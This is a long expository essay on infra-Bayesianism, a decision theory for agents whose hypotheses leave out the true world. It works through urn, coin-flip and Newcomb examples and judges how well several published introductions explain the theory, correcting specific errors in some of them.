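# Introductions to infra-Bayesianism: what they explain and how accurately

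## What is infra-Bayesianism, and what does an introduction to it have to explain?

Infra-Bayesianism is a mathematical theory of how an agent can learn and make decisions when none of its hypotheses is a true description of the world. Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, and Alexander Appel, who posts online as Diffractor, began publishing it in August 2020 as a series of technical posts on the forums LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum. The theory is part of Kosoy's Learning-Theoretic Agenda, a research programme that aims to prove statements about how an AI will behave over time in an environment nobody has fully described.

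Much of the vocabulary comes from ordinary Bayesian decision theory. An environment receives the agent's actions and returns observations. A hypothesis is a possible description of the environment. A prior is the set of probabilities the agent gives its hypotheses before seeing any evidence. A policy specifies what the agent will do after every possible history of actions and observations. The expected utility of a policy is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. A Bayesian agent follows the policy with the highest expected utility and revises its probabilities by Bayes' rule as it learns.

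A setting is realizable if the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses, and non-realizable otherwise. More exactly, the prior must give the true environment a probability above zero (Gelb 2025, *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*). Most of the reassuring theorems about Bayesian learners assume a realizable setting. *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (Diffractor and Vanessa 2020) concludes that this setting is only a toy model for any agent acting in the real world, because the world contains the agent and other things at least as complicated. It proposes using hypotheses that can describe just some property of the environment, such as "every other bit is a 0", and leave the rest unspecified.

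### An urn with at most 25 red balls

An urn holds 100 balls, each red or black, and someone is about to draw one. An agent knows only that at most 25 are red, so it has no grounds for thinking 10 red balls likelier than 20. This is Knightian uncertainty, uncertainty to which the agent assigns no probabilities. It is named after the economist Frank Knight, who wrote about it in 1921.

A Bayesian would pick a probability of red anyway. The alternative is to keep every probability that fits the facts, so the agent's belief is the whole range from 0 to 0.25. Such a range is a credal set, a closed and convex set of probability distributions. "Closed" means that the set includes its end points, and "convex" that it includes every weighted average of its members. The urn allows only 26 compositions, since balls come in whole numbers, but filling in the gaps doesn't change the lowest expected value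 of any bet. A bet's expected value changes linearly with the probability of red, so its lowest value is always at one end of the range.

The agent chooses by the worst-case rule. It works out the worst expected result of each option over the set, then takes the option whose worst expected result is best. Suppose a winning bet pays 1 and a losing bet pays 0, and let p be the probability of red.

- A bet on red has expected value p. Its lowest value for p between 0 and 0.25 is 0, when the urn holds no red balls.
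- A bet on black has expected value 1 − p. Its lowest value is 0.75, when the urn holds 25 red balls.

So the agent bets on black and gets at least 0.75 in expectation. Kosoy and Appel use the name Murphy for the imagined adversary who sees what the agent will do and then picks the worst member of the set.

A Bayesian who thought all 26 compositions equally likely would also bet on black, with an expected value of 0.875, so the example does not show that credal sets lead to better choices. The two agents differ in the prices they would accept. The Bayesian would buy a bet on red for anything under 0.125 and sell one for anything over it. The agent with the credal set would pay nothing for a bet on red and sell one only for 0.25 or more, so at prices in between it would neither buy nor sell.

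Some patterns of choice fit a set of probabilities but no single probability. The standard example, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014), is Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 urn, which holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, and would also rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow". With a single probability, the first preference requires red to be more likely than blue, and the second requires blue to be more likely than red. The worst-case rule yields both preferences, because red guarantees a 1/3 chance of winning and blue guarantees 0, while "blue or yellow" guarantees 2/3 and "red or yellow" only 1/3.

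### What the full theory adds

All of this predates infra-Bayesianism. Philosophers and statisticians have worked with sets of probabilities for decades, and the term "credal set" comes from Isaac Levi. An agent with one credal set and the worst-case rule has the simplest kind of infra-Bayesian hypothesis but uses little else from the theory.

The first addition is a prior over many hypotheses, each of which may itself be a set. Suppose the agent gives probability 0.8 to the hypothesis "at most 25 red" and 0.2 to the hypothesis "at least 60 red". A bet on black is worth at least 0.75 under "at most 25 red" and, since the urn might be entirely red, 0 under "at least 60 red". The agent takes the worst case within each hypothesis and averages these values using the hypotheses' probabilities, which gives 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.6. A bet on red comes out at 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12, so the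 agent prefers black. If both hypotheses were instead merged into one set without weights, Murphy could make the urn all black or all red, so each bet would be worth 0 and the agent would have no reason to prefer either.

Where a designer draws that line affects how well the agent performs. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built a small infra-Bayesian agent and tested it on a slot machine with two arms, which paid out with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3. In "risky" worlds the better arm also carried some chance of losing 1000. The agent had ordinary probabilities for which arm was better, and Knightian uncertainty about whether the world was risky. This protected it from the effects of a badly wrong prior, but made it do worse than a well-informed Bayesian when risky worlds were rare. When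 99% of worlds were risky, its median regret (its shortfall against a player who knew the true world) was 9.6, compared with 609.6 for a Bayesian agent that had put the chance of a risky world at 1%. A Bayesian with the correct figure of 99% did exactly as well as the infra-Bayesian. When 99% of worlds were safe, the infra-Bayesian's median regret was 39.6, against 0.4 for a Bayesian with the correct prior.

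The next concept is the a-measure, a pair (m, b) that generalises a member of a credal set. Here m is a measure, which is like a probability distribution except that its total need not be 1, and b is a number. To value a bet, the agent takes the bet's expectation under m and adds b, which represents value already secured in branches that observation has since ruled out. An infradistribution is a set of a-measures that meets certain conditions, and a bet's value under it is the lowest value that any of its a-measures gives. One condition fixes the scale by requiring that a bet that always pays 0 be worth 0 and one that always pays 1 be worth 1. A credal set is the special case in which every m totals 1 and every b is 0.

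The extra generality can change what an agent does. Suppose an agent has half a dollar and can stake any part of it, at even odds, on black from the original urn. Each cent staked raises the worst-case expectation by half a cent, so the agent stakes everything. With a credal set and a single bet on offer, the agent always stakes all or nothing. An infradistribution can lead to a different choice. Suppose it is generated by two a-measures, one with mass 3 on outcome 0 and the other with mass 1 on outcome 1, and b = 0 in both. If the agent stakes x on outcome 1, its position is worth 3(0.5 − x) under the first a-measure and 0.5 + x under the second. The lower of these values is highest when they are equal, at x = 0.25, so the agent stakes exactly half its money, which no credal set could lead it to do.

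When an environment can react to the agent, as an urn cannot, a hypothesis takes the form of a law, which assigns to each policy a set of distributions over histories. Diffractor and Vanessa found that using a plain set of environments instead carries redundant information. Suppose an agent may press one of two buttons, once, and the set contains an environment in which both buttons turn on a light and an environment in which neither does. Adding a third environment, in which only the left button works, makes no difference under any policy, because whichever button the agent plans to press, the possible results are still "light" and "no light". A law avoids this redundancy by recording only what each policy can lead to.

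Last, the theory handles Newcombian problems, where what happens depends on the agent's policy, typically because someone has predicted it. In an ordinary environment, what happens depends only on the actions the agent actually takes. Murphy chooses an environment after seeing the policy, so a hypothesis can contain one environment for each possible prediction, and the theory only needs a way to stop Murphy from choosing one whose prediction is false. The 2020 version used the Nirvana trick, which gives a very high or infinite reward wherever the agent's action contradicts the prediction. Gelb's *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* sets out a newer version, in which probability mass vanishes when the prediction is contradicted. This version uses supracontributions, which are closed, convex and downward-closed sets of measures with total mass at most 1, where the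 missing mass represents logical contradiction. ("Downward-closed" means that if a measure is in the set, so is every smaller one.) The newer version gives the right answer only under a condition called pseudocausality, which means roughly that the problem must not depend on what the agent would do in situations that have probability zero under its policy.

### Utility or loss

Introductions to infra-Bayesianism differ in whether they use utility or loss, which reverses the signs. Kosoy and Appel's first posts use utility, where more is better, so the worst case is the lowest value (the infimum) and the rule is maximin. Most of Gelb's posts use loss, where less is better, so the worst case is the highest value (the supremum) and the rule is minimax. In a footnote to *Crisp Supra-Decision Processes*, Gelb associates "infra" with an infimum over rewards and "supra" with a supremum over losses.

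For credal sets, the conversion only requires setting the loss to 1 minus the utility. In the original urn, a bet on black then has a worst-case loss of 0.25 instead of a utility of 0.75. A bet on red has a worst-case loss of 1 instead of a utility of 0, so the agent still bets on black.

Readers have to be more careful with supracontributions, because missing mass contributes no loss and so is good for the agent. If a measure puts 0.6 on black and 0.2 on red, with 0.2 missing, the expected loss of a bet on black is 0.2. The matching expected utility is 0.8, because the missing 0.2 has to count as if it had the maximum utility of 1. A reader who counted only the winning outcome would get 0.6. Treating missing mass this way is a mild form of the Nirvana trick, with a reward of 1 instead of an infinite one. In the older notation, the same measure is an a-measure whose b equals the missing mass,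 so to this extent supracontributions and a-measures differ only in whether they count loss or utility.

Several names changed as well:

| Earlier posts | Gelb's sequence | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| utility, infimum, maximin | loss, supremum, minimax | the worst-case rule |
| crisp infradistribution | credal set | closed, convex set of probability distributions |
| belief function | law | map from policies to sets of distributions over histories |
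| ultracontribution | supracontribution | set of measures with total at most 1, as above |

Usage is inconsistent even within one author's work. Gelb's opening post uses payoffs, while *Crisp Supra-Decision Processes* puts an "infrakernel" (a map whose values are sets of distributions) inside a "supra-MDP", a decision process defined with losses. Aryal and colleagues returned to rewards and maximin in 2026.

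### Six tests for an introduction

In the comments under Lorxus's *Untangling Infrabayesianism* (2023), a technical retelling of the theory, a reader without the mathematical background summarized it as follows: keep a convex set of probability distributions, remove any that observation shows to be impossible, and choose by the lowest expected value among those that remain. The reader suspected that this was wrong but could not tell why. The summary works for the urn, but it leaves out the weights between hypotheses, the value that an update must carry forward, and everything in infra-Bayesianism that is not a credal set. A good introduction should enable its reader to identify these omissions, and the tests below mostly check whether it does.

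1. Does it explain why one prior fails? Remarking that priors are hard to choose is not enough, since Bayesians know that. The introduction has to show what goes wrong for an agent whose prior excludes the truth. A reader of Larsen's *Infra-Bayesianism Distillation* (2022) asked why one should not keep Bayesian beliefs and simply adopt a better decision theory, and the question deserves an answer.
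2. Does it confine worst-case reasoning to within each hypothesis? A reader who misses this will picture an agent paralysed by the worst thing imaginable. In the example with two hypotheses, the mistake lowers the value of a bet on black from 0.6 to 0.
3. Does it say what is guaranteed, and relative to what? The urn agent's 0.75 is a floor. If 10 balls are red, its bet is worth 0.9. If 40 are red, the hypothesis was false, the bet is worth 0.6, and the theory promised nothing. For an agent that learns, the guarantees concern regret, the gap between a policy's result and that of the best policy for the hypothesis in question.
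4. Does it explain why updating needs off-history value? This is the expected utility the agent would have received in branches that its observations have ruled out. The usual rule for sets of probabilities, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, conditions each member of the set separately and forgets those branches. An agent that follows the usual rule can end up abandoning the plan it had rightly judged best.
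5. Does it state when the treatment of predictors fails? Newcomb's problem is the theory's showpiece and it works. A reader who sees only that example will think the method more general than it is.
6. Does it separate credal sets from general infradistributions? Keeping to credal sets is a sensible way to teach, and Gelb does so openly for three of the five parts of *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*. The trouble comes when a reader is left thinking that credal sets are the whole theory.

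No short essay could pass all six, and leaving a point out is a smaller fault than getting it wrong.

### The main introductions, 2020 to 2026

- August 2020: Diffractor and Vanessa, the original sequence of technical forum posts.
- January 2021: adamShimi's *Infra-Bayesianism Unwrapped*, a guided reading of the original posts.
- March 2021: Daniel Filan (2021), a podcast interview with Kosoy, with transcript (episode 5 of the series AXRP).
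- April 2022: Filan (2022), *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, a second interview with transcript (episode 14), which goes over the basics before turning to a later extension of the theory.
- 2022: Jan Kirchner's *Elementary Infra-Bayesianism*, an informal essay.
- May 2022: Larsen, a short distillation on realizability and decision theory.
- April 2023: Matolcsi's *A very non-technical explanation of the basics of infra-Bayesianism*, an essay for general readers.
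- May 2023: nLab's *infra-Bayesianism*, a few lines by contributors to a mathematics wiki.
- 2023: Lorxus, a 28-page PDF for readers with some topology and measure theory, with a gentler companion post, *An Elementary Introduction to Infra-Bayesianism*.
- From May 2025: Brittany Gelb, *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, a five-part sequence of posts with separate proof sections, which Kosoy and Appel now recommend in place of their own.
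- May 2026: Aryal and colleagues, a workshop paper with a compact summary of the theory and a working program.

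## What did the original posts and the guided readings of them offer a newcomer?

Appel had planned to gather Kosoy's scattered posts on "incomplete models", an earlier form of the idea that a hypothesis may describe only part of the world, into one short post. The mathematics turned out not to work, but Kosoy found a more general version that did, and five months later the two published an introduction and a long technical sequence. They warned readers of "the math textbook issue", meaning that every concept builds on the ones before it, so nobody can take in the sequence at one sitting. They also invited readers to a group reading on a chat server, where Kosoy and Appel could answer questions.

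### The order of ideas in 2020

The introduction begins with realizable and non-realizable settings, moves from predicting a string of bits to acting in an environment, and brings in Murphy. Kosoy and Appel then list three requirements the theory must meet before an agent can sensibly choose policies by their worst case over a set of environments.

1. Updating must be dynamically consistent. If the agent's best plan at the outset includes "if the coin lands heads, say tails", the agent should still want to say tails once the coin has landed heads.
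2. Two hypotheses that behave alike in every relevant respect must count as one.
3. The theory must cover problems in which the environment responds to the agent's policy, by means of the Nirvana trick. Kosoy and Appel had in mind the puzzles that motivate updateless decision theory (UDT), in which an agent follows the policy it would have committed to before observing anything.

Most of the rest of the post addresses this list. In a coin example with two possible environments, an agent that updates each environment separately abandons its own best plan, which shows why a hypothesis needs measures of different sizes and the extra number b. The post then uses the redundancy in sets of environments, illustrated by the two-button example above, to introduce belief functions, now called laws. This is good teaching because readers see a plain set of distributions fail at a specific task before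 they meet its replacement, and those who stop after this post can already say what b is for.

Kosoy and Appel also make the post harder than it needs to be by going straight past a-measures to sa-measures, which are pairs (m, b) in which m may be negative in places as long as b is large enough to compensate. In the urn, for instance, m could put −0.3 on red and 0.5 on black, with b = 0.3. Under this pair, every bet that pays between 0 and 1 has a value of at least 0. They say negative measures appear only in intermediate steps, so a newcomer could do without them until the proofs.

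A digression also explains why the agent's policies are deterministic. The Nirvana trick gives the agent infinite reward for contradicting a prediction. Randomizing would break the trick, because even a 1% chance of a contradiction makes the expected reward infinite. Diffractor and Vanessa therefore place the randomness in the environment. The agent deterministically chooses which bits to feed into a random number generator, which may be biased, insecure or missing. The solution is elegant, but readers have to follow the repair of a trick whose purpose they have barely absorbed.

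The introduction assumes a lot of background knowledge. It mentions AIXI and Solomonoff induction (idealized Bayesian learners that no computer could run), VC theory (a branch of statistical learning theory) and decision puzzles such as Death in Damascus, mostly without explaining them. The two technical posts published a day later require topology and functional analysis. LessWrong's index of posts on the theory lists reading times of 14 minutes for the introduction, 29 and 39 minutes for the two technical posts, and a combined 153 minutes for their five proof sections. One reviewer called the sequence a favourite among the year's work on the foundations of agency but admitted not understanding it.

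The more serious gap concerns the prior. Kosoy and Appel mention only in their preview of later posts that an agent can give weights to several hypotheses, so someone who reads only the introduction could think that Murphy chooses from everything the agent can imagine. The missing explanation is in the comments, where a reader asked whether a gambler at a slot machine who might be killed by a meteor at any moment would think of nothing but the meteor.

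Suppose that playing is worth 0.7 in normal conditions and 0 if the meteor comes, while saying goodbye to one's family is worth 0.1 either way. If the agent has full Knightian uncertainty about the meteor, playing has a worst case of 0, so the agent says goodbye. If the agent instead gives probability 0.95 to "conditions are normal" and 0.05 to "anything could happen", playing is worth 0.95 × 0.7 + 0.05 × 0 = 0.665 and saying goodbye is still worth 0.1, so the agent plays. A hypothesis under which every action has the same value does not affect the decision, however bad that hypothesis is. This reply does more to prevent the common misreading of the theory than anything in the post above it.

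### An introduction its authors no longer recommend

In a notice now at the top of the post, Diffractor and Vanessa say they don't currently recommend the sequence as an introduction, because its notation is obsolete and its presentation is "not optimized for pedagogy". They refer readers to Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* instead. The notice is undated, but it cannot be older than May 2025, when Gelb's first post appeared.

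Both reasons are sound. The terms have changed, as the table in the previous section showed, and so has some of the mathematics. Part of the fourth post, *Less Basic Inframeasure Theory*, contains results about topology that turned out to be wrong or to concern the wrong topology. The order of the original posts also suits teaching less well than that of *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*. The 2020 posts introduced sa-measures in the first post, whereas Gelb spends the whole second part on ordinary reinforcement learning, including regret and learnability, before introducing any set of distributions, and leaves everything more general than credal sets until the fifth part.

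A researcher may still need the old sequence despite the notice. Its authors point out that it contains some results not covered anywhere else.

Years earlier, in a review posted under the introduction, Appel still endorsed the work but thought that many of the later posts could by then be explained better from scratch. The main example was the Nirvana trick, which had gone from a "weird hack that happens to work" to something that follows from the mathematics once the definitions are as elegant as possible. Appel was then working on a "living textbook" that would explain everything from the beginning and change as the theory changed.

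When someone compiling a curriculum asked for a public version, Appel recommended a set of exercises instead. LessWrong's index, whose entries run to December 2025, lists no textbook. It is hard to write a textbook on a theory whose authors keep finding better definitions, and their later revisions also made other people's guides out of date.

### Rebuilding the theory from exercises

Appel described the "Infra-exercises" as the exercise section of a textbook, with all the problems a reader would need to reinvent a good part of the theory. Appel argued that people remember mathematics better when they have proved it themselves, and that working through problems would teach more than "slogging through the old posts". But the exercises included little explanation of why anyone should want the theory.

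Appel had also received little feedback. The difficulty of the problems had not been calibrated, and anyone giving useful comments had to work through all of them. Appel kept sending the drafts to one person at a time, but thought it best to release the sheets one at a time and have a group solve each sheet together.

One exercise sheet, *Infra-Exercises, Part 1* (Diffractor, Parker and Garrod, 2022), came out in September 2022. Jack Parker, Connall Garrod and Thomas Larsen added definitions, proof sketches and commentary to Appel's problems. Larsen also wrote the *Distillation* of the same year, and Parker and Garrod made a series of beginners' videos, which followed three weeks after the sheet. Appel promised more sheets, unpolished if necessary, but the index lists no second part.

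The sheet leads up to what Appel calls the Fundamental Theorem of Inframeasures. (An inframeasure is roughly an infradistribution without the condition that fixes its scale.) Problem 3 contains the main idea in miniature. Take a function f from numbers to numbers, and think of f(x) as the value an agent places on a bet that pays x. The function has four properties:

- It is concave, so a mixture of two bets is worth at least the same mixture of their values.
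- It is monotone, so a bet that pays more is never worth less.
- It is 1-Lipschitz, which means that changing the payment by some amount changes the value by no more than that amount.
- It is 0-increasing, which means that f(0) is at least 0.

The reader has to show that f is the infimum, or lower boundary, of the straight lines that lie on or above it, and that all of these lines have the same four properties. An earlier problem establishes that lines above a concave function get arbitrarily close to it at every point, so the reader only has to prove the properties.

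A reader who posted solutions under *Infra-Exercises, Part 1* argued, roughly, that every line above f has a slope m between 0 and 1 and a non-negative height b at zero. A line that sloped downwards would eventually fall below f on the right, because f never decreases. A line with a slope of more than 1 would eventually fall below f on the left, because f can drop by at most 1 for each step of 1. At 0, the line is at least as high as f(0), which is at least 0.

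In a world with a single possible outcome, the pair (m, b) is an a-measure, which values a bet that pays x at mx + b. If f(x) is the smaller of x and 0.25 + 0.5x, the two lines correspond to the a-measures (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.25). A bet that pays 0.2 is worth 0.2 under (1, 0) and 0.35 under (0.5, 0.25), so the agent values it at 0.2. A bet that pays 0.8 is worth 0.8 and 0.65 respectively, so the agent values it at 0.65. Murphy picks the a-measure, so the agent's valuation at each x is the lowest that any a-measure in the set gives.

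Later problems replace the number x with a payment for each outcome, and the lines generalize to a-measures. The reader who posted solutions seems not to have foreseen where the problems were leading, and wrote at the end, "Oh hey, worst case selection! That's neat."

I think this is the best thing the sheet has to teach, and it is easy to miss in the prose introductions.

The theorem shows that any way of valuing bets with the four properties amounts to taking the worst case over some set of a-measures, so worst-case reasoning follows from those properties and isn't a separate assumption. Concavity is the property that makes the agent cautious, since an agent that went by the best case would value bets by a convex function. Unlike the 2020 posts, the theorem has a 1-Lipschitz condition that limits the total of m to 1, which rules out a-measures such as the one with mass 3 in the staking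 example above.

The sheet suits a narrower audience than its friendly purpose implies. A commenter pointed out that people without a mathematical background would need a guide to writing proofs. Without one, they might get stuck or believe they had proved something when they hadn't.

### A map of the theory and a simpler case

adamShimi's *Infra-Bayesianism Unwrapped*, from January 2021, is for people who want to read the original posts and keep getting lost. It has three parts: the problem and the earlier research on it, an overview of the theory, and a single path through the posts that ends at Newcomb's problem. adamShimi suggests either reading it quickly for a rough map or spending between two hours and an afternoon on it.

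The guide opens with three assumptions behind Kosoy's research: that AI alignment needs more than experimental evidence that a system is safe, that the stronger guarantees must come from a mathematical theory, and that the best candidate is a theory of reinforcement learning. adamShimi thought that nearly all alignment researchers accepted the first assumption, and that the real dispute was over whether useful mathematical guarantees exist. The assumptions matter to readers deciding whether the theory is worth studying for AI safety. The theorems don't depend on them, so readers interested in decision theory for its own sake can ignore them.

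The account of earlier work gives background that Kosoy and Appel had covered in only a few sentences. Logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved them, already gave guarantees in a non-realizable setting. Kosoy's work on incomplete models extended this to forecasting: if the true environment has some property that the learner can compute, the learner's predictions come to reflect it. Those guarantees are about the accuracy of predictions, but an agent that acts needs guarantees about utility, and adamShimi presents infra-Bayesianism as the step from the first kind of guarantee to the second. Kosoy and Appel discovered much of the older literature on imprecise probability only after finishing most of their research.

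adamShimi's most useful simplification is to consider only histories up to some fixed length, so that there are finitely many outcomes. A measure is then a list of numbers, an a-measure is the same list with b added at the end, and functional analysis gives way to linear algebra. In the urn with 25 red balls, the a-measure is (0.25, 0.75, 0). A bet on black is (0, 1, 1), where the last 1 is there to pick up b. Multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding gives 0.75, the value found earlier.

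adamShimi then goes through the conditions that define an infradistribution. Several of them require enlarging the set, without changing the value of any bet, by adding its limit points, all weighted averages of its members, and every sum of a member and an sa-measure. Two sets that assign the same values then become the same set, which is how the theory meets the second desideratum. adamShimi also admits not knowing where one of the technical conditions matters, which helps readers who would otherwise blame themselves for not seeing it.

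In explaining why sa-measures are added, adamShimi mistakenly writes that the new points have strictly more measure and expected utility. Adding the pair from the urn example, with −0.3 on red, 0.5 on black and b = 0.3, reduces the measure on red and leaves the value of a bet on red unchanged, because −0.3 + 0.3 = 0. The correct reason for adding sa-measures is that doing so makes no bet paying between 0 and 1 worth less.

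adamShimi explains in some detail the theorem that turns a set of a-measures into a function that values bets, with the same picture of lines above a curve that underlies the exercises. The guide gives the converse without proof. It also makes explicit something that Kosoy and Appel had left implicit, that under suitable conditions a belief function returns an infradistribution for each policy. On the other hand, it names the infra-Bayesian version of Bayes' theorem without working through it, and leaves out the results on learning almost entirely.

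### A second attempt with new notation

Lorxus, a mathematician and alignment researcher, published *Untangling Infrabayesianism* on 1 August 2023 as a short post linking to a PDF of about 12,000 words. Lorxus blames the difficulty of the original posts on unclear or missing notation, philosophical digressions at the start and throughout, and mathematics that gets denser as it goes on. *Untangling Infrabayesianism* replaces much of the notation and terminology, so not having studied the original closely is an advantage. A dictionary at the end translates between the old and new versions.

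The drawback is that Lorxus expects more background than adamShimi does. Lorxus asks for some decision theory, linear algebra, basic topology and a little measure theory, and suggests that readers check whether they know why no reasonable measure can assign a size to every subset of an interval. When a commenter asked what this meant, Lorxus divided the interval into classes of numbers that differ by fractions, and claimed that these classes cannot all have size 0 because the sizes would add up to 0. This argument fails because there are uncountably many classes, and sizes have to add up only over countable collections.

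The standard proof takes one number from each class to form a new set, then shifts that set by every fraction between 0 and 1, wrapping round at the end. The resulting copies are countably many and fill the interval, and if shifting a set does not change its size, they all have the same size. If that size is 0, the total is 0, and if it is positive, the total is infinite, so the total can never be 1. The mistake is irrelevant to infra-Bayesianism, but it would have confused a newcomer who used the comment to check whether they were ready.

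Readers without the prerequisites mostly asked for a different document. The reader whose summary of the theory appeared in the previous section knew some linear algebra but no measure theory, and asked whether there was a better route than learning both fields first. Another asked for a single page and then drafted one. In the draft, an agent may be at least 10% confident of rain tomorrow and at least 75% confident of no rain, and have no opinion on whether the chance of rain is 15% or 20%. Lorxus called the draft approximately correct as the motivation. That is fair, but the draft only describes a credal set running from 0.10 to 0.25, which is the same idea as the urn example, and a reader could accept all of it without suspecting that the theory contains anything more.

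In September 2023, CarolusRenniusVitellius published a gentler companion, *An Elementary Introduction to Infra-Bayesianism*, which Lorxus now recommends to readers who find the PDF too technical. When asked for a version in everyday words, Lorxus doubted that it was still worth writing, since the foundations had changed so much, but offered to try a short account of the motivation.

### The two readings against the six tests

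The guide by adamShimi gives about half of the explanation of why one prior fails. It explains well why the truth lies outside the agent's hypotheses. The agent is smaller than the world it belongs to, and even a true hypothesis that the agent could write down is useless if it takes too long to compute. But the guide never shows a Bayesian agent failing. Lorxus's post names non-realizability as a problem the theory handles and assumes the reader already sees why it matters.

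adamShimi's guide is weakest on the prior over hypotheses. It tells readers to use an infradistribution "just like a prior over environments" and to take the worst case over all the environments considered. This is compatible with the theory, because an infradistribution can have the weights built in. For example, mixing the two urn hypotheses from the previous section according to their weights gives a single credal set in which the probability of red ranges from 0.12 to 0.4, and both bets keep their earlier values. But the guide never shows how to build such a set, and a reader could easily pool the hypotheses without weights. Lorxus's post doesn't mention weights either.

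Neither adamShimi nor Lorxus tells a newcomer plainly what the theory guarantees. adamShimi says it gives guarantees about worst-case expected utility but doesn't mention regret, even though the guide presents the whole theory as a contribution to learning. Lorxus introduces it as a decision theory that still allows "nontrivial inference and planning", which describes what the agent can do but not how well it will do it.

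adamShimi is much better on updating. The guide identifies two separate faults in the usual rule, which forgets how strongly each environment predicted the evidence and also forgets the off-history value. The main illustration is less apt. In Parfit's hitchhiker, a driver will rescue a stranded traveller only after predicting that the traveller will pay on reaching town, and a traveller who decides afresh in town won't pay. This shows why commitment can be valuable, but the difficulty arises for an agent with a single probability distribution too. The coin example in the original introduction isolates what goes wrong with sets, and adamShimi refers to it without working it through.

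adamShimi's guide covers the test on predictors in most depth. It distinguishes causal, pseudocausal and acausal hypotheses, and explains why a version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes can fall outside the pseudocausal class. A perfect predictor fills the large box only if the agent would take that box alone on seeing it full. An agent that always takes both boxes and an agent that takes both only when the large box is empty behave identically when it is empty. But only the first agent can face an empty box, because the predictor would have filled it for the second. The outcome therefore depends on how the agent would act in a situation it never encounters, so pseudocausality fails. If the predictor sometimes errs, a full box and an empty box both have some probability, and pseudocausality holds.

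adamShimi reaches the right conclusion but swaps the two agents, and has the predictor fill the box for the one that would take both. A careful reader will be puzzled by this, and a trusting one will learn the problem backwards. Lorxus's post says only that the theory can deal with UDT puzzles and gives no hint of a limit.

adamShimi's guide keeps credal sets and general infradistributions distinct by using the finite case, where b is visible as the last entry in a list. Lorxus's PDF is for people who can follow the general definition. The comments under it suggest that other readers understood little of that definition, since both summaries readers offered there stop at credal sets.

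## How do introductions argue that a single prior is not enough?

Among the introductions, Gelb's first post and Thomas Larsen's *Distillation* argue most fully that a single prior is not enough. Both say that an agent can go badly wrong if its prior excludes the truth, and that the prior of any real-world agent does exclude it. The first claim is easy to illustrate, but the second is harder to establish than either Gelb or Larsen suggests, as some of their readers noticed.

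In *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, Gelb starts with the case where a Bayesian agent's prior includes the true environment. A theorem of Blackwell and Dubins implies that the agent's predictions then converge to the true probabilities as long as it keeps following the same policy, though it may remain wrong about what would have happened under another policy. But the theorem applies only in this realizable setting, and no prior can include every environment.

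### Three sequences of coin flips

Gelb's example is an agent watching a coin being flipped. The agent assumes that the flips are independent, that each has the same unknown chance of heads, and that every value of this chance is equally likely. Its predictions then follow Laplace's rule of succession, so after h heads in N flips, it assigns probability (h + 1)/(N + 2) to heads on the next flip.

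If the coin really is a biased coin, the rule's estimate converges to the true bias in the long run. With 70 heads in 100 flips, it gives 71/102, or about 0.696. Gelb counts this prior as well specified, which is reasonable but doesn't fit the post's own definition. Gelb calls a prior misspecified when it gives the truth a probability of zero, and a prior spread evenly over a continuum gives every exact bias a probability of zero. The definition suits a countable list of hypotheses, but for a continuum the condition should be that every interval around the true bias has a positive probability.

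In Gelb's next sequence, tails and heads alternate. The rule's prediction converges to 1/2. Gelb considers this a reasonable approximation, since no other single bias would describe the sequence better.

The last sequence comes in blocks that double in length: 1 head, 2 tails, 4 heads, 8 tails and so on. At the end of each block, the rule gives these predictions:

| Flips so far | Heads so far | Probability of heads | What comes next |
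|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2/3 | 2 tails |
| 3 | 1 | 2/5 | 4 heads |
| 7 | 5 | 6/9 = 2/3 | 8 tails |
| 15 | 5 | 6/17 ≈ 0.35 | 16 heads |
| 31 | 21 | 22/33 = 2/3 | 32 tails |

After seven flips, the agent thinks heads is twice as likely as tails, but the next eight flips are all tails. The same mistake recurs at the end of every block and takes longer to correct each time. It takes three tails for the probability of heads to fall back to 1/2 in the block of 8, and eleven in the block of 32. Gelb concludes that the rule never approximates this sequence well.

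How well the agent approximates a sequence doesn't determine whether it would make money betting on it. Suppose it bets a dollar at even odds on whichever outcome it thinks likelier, and doesn't bet when it thinks the two are equally likely. In the alternating sequence, which Gelb calls reasonably approximated, it loses every bet it makes, because it thinks tails slightly likelier after every tail and the next flip is always heads. In the doubling blocks, which defeat the rule, it bets the wrong way for roughly the first third of each block and the right way for most of the rest. Over the first 63 flips it wins 36 bets and loses 21, so it gains $15.

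Gelb's ranking does hold for the size of the error. After 101 alternating flips, the agent gives tails a probability of 0.505, and a one-cent fee would deter it from the bet. Just before the eight tails in the doubling sequence, it would risk almost two dollars to win one on heads. Anyone who knew the pattern and could choose when to bet would make a large profit from the agent. The loss from a misspecified prior therefore depends on which decisions the agent faces and whether somebody else chooses them.

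An obvious reply is to add the missing pattern to the prior. If a Bayesian gives 1% to "tails and heads alternate, starting with tails" and 99% to Laplace's model, it will be about 97% sure of alternation after ten alternating flips. This is because Laplace's model gives that exact series a probability of only 1 in 2,772. Any pattern is easy to include once somebody has thought of it, so an argument that a single prior is not enough has to show that something important will always be missing.

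### The two-bit world

Larsen's example uses a smaller world, and its agent fails more badly. The world consists of two bits, with four possible states: A (0, 0), B (0, 1), C (1, 0) and D (1, 1). The true state is D, but the agent's prior gives positive probability only to A, B and C. When the agent sees that the first bit is 1, it rules out A and B and becomes certain of C.

The agent would now bet any amount, at any odds, that the second bit is 0. If it then saw that the bit was 1, Bayes' rule would require dividing zero by zero. Predictions made with Laplace's rule at least change with the evidence, but in the two-bit world no observation can correct the agent's belief.

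The remedy is just as obvious, since the agent can include all four states. Larsen agrees that a reasonable agent would do so, but says that an agent in the real world cannot, both because it is part of the world it has to model and because that world is too complicated.

### Can an agent model a world that contains it?

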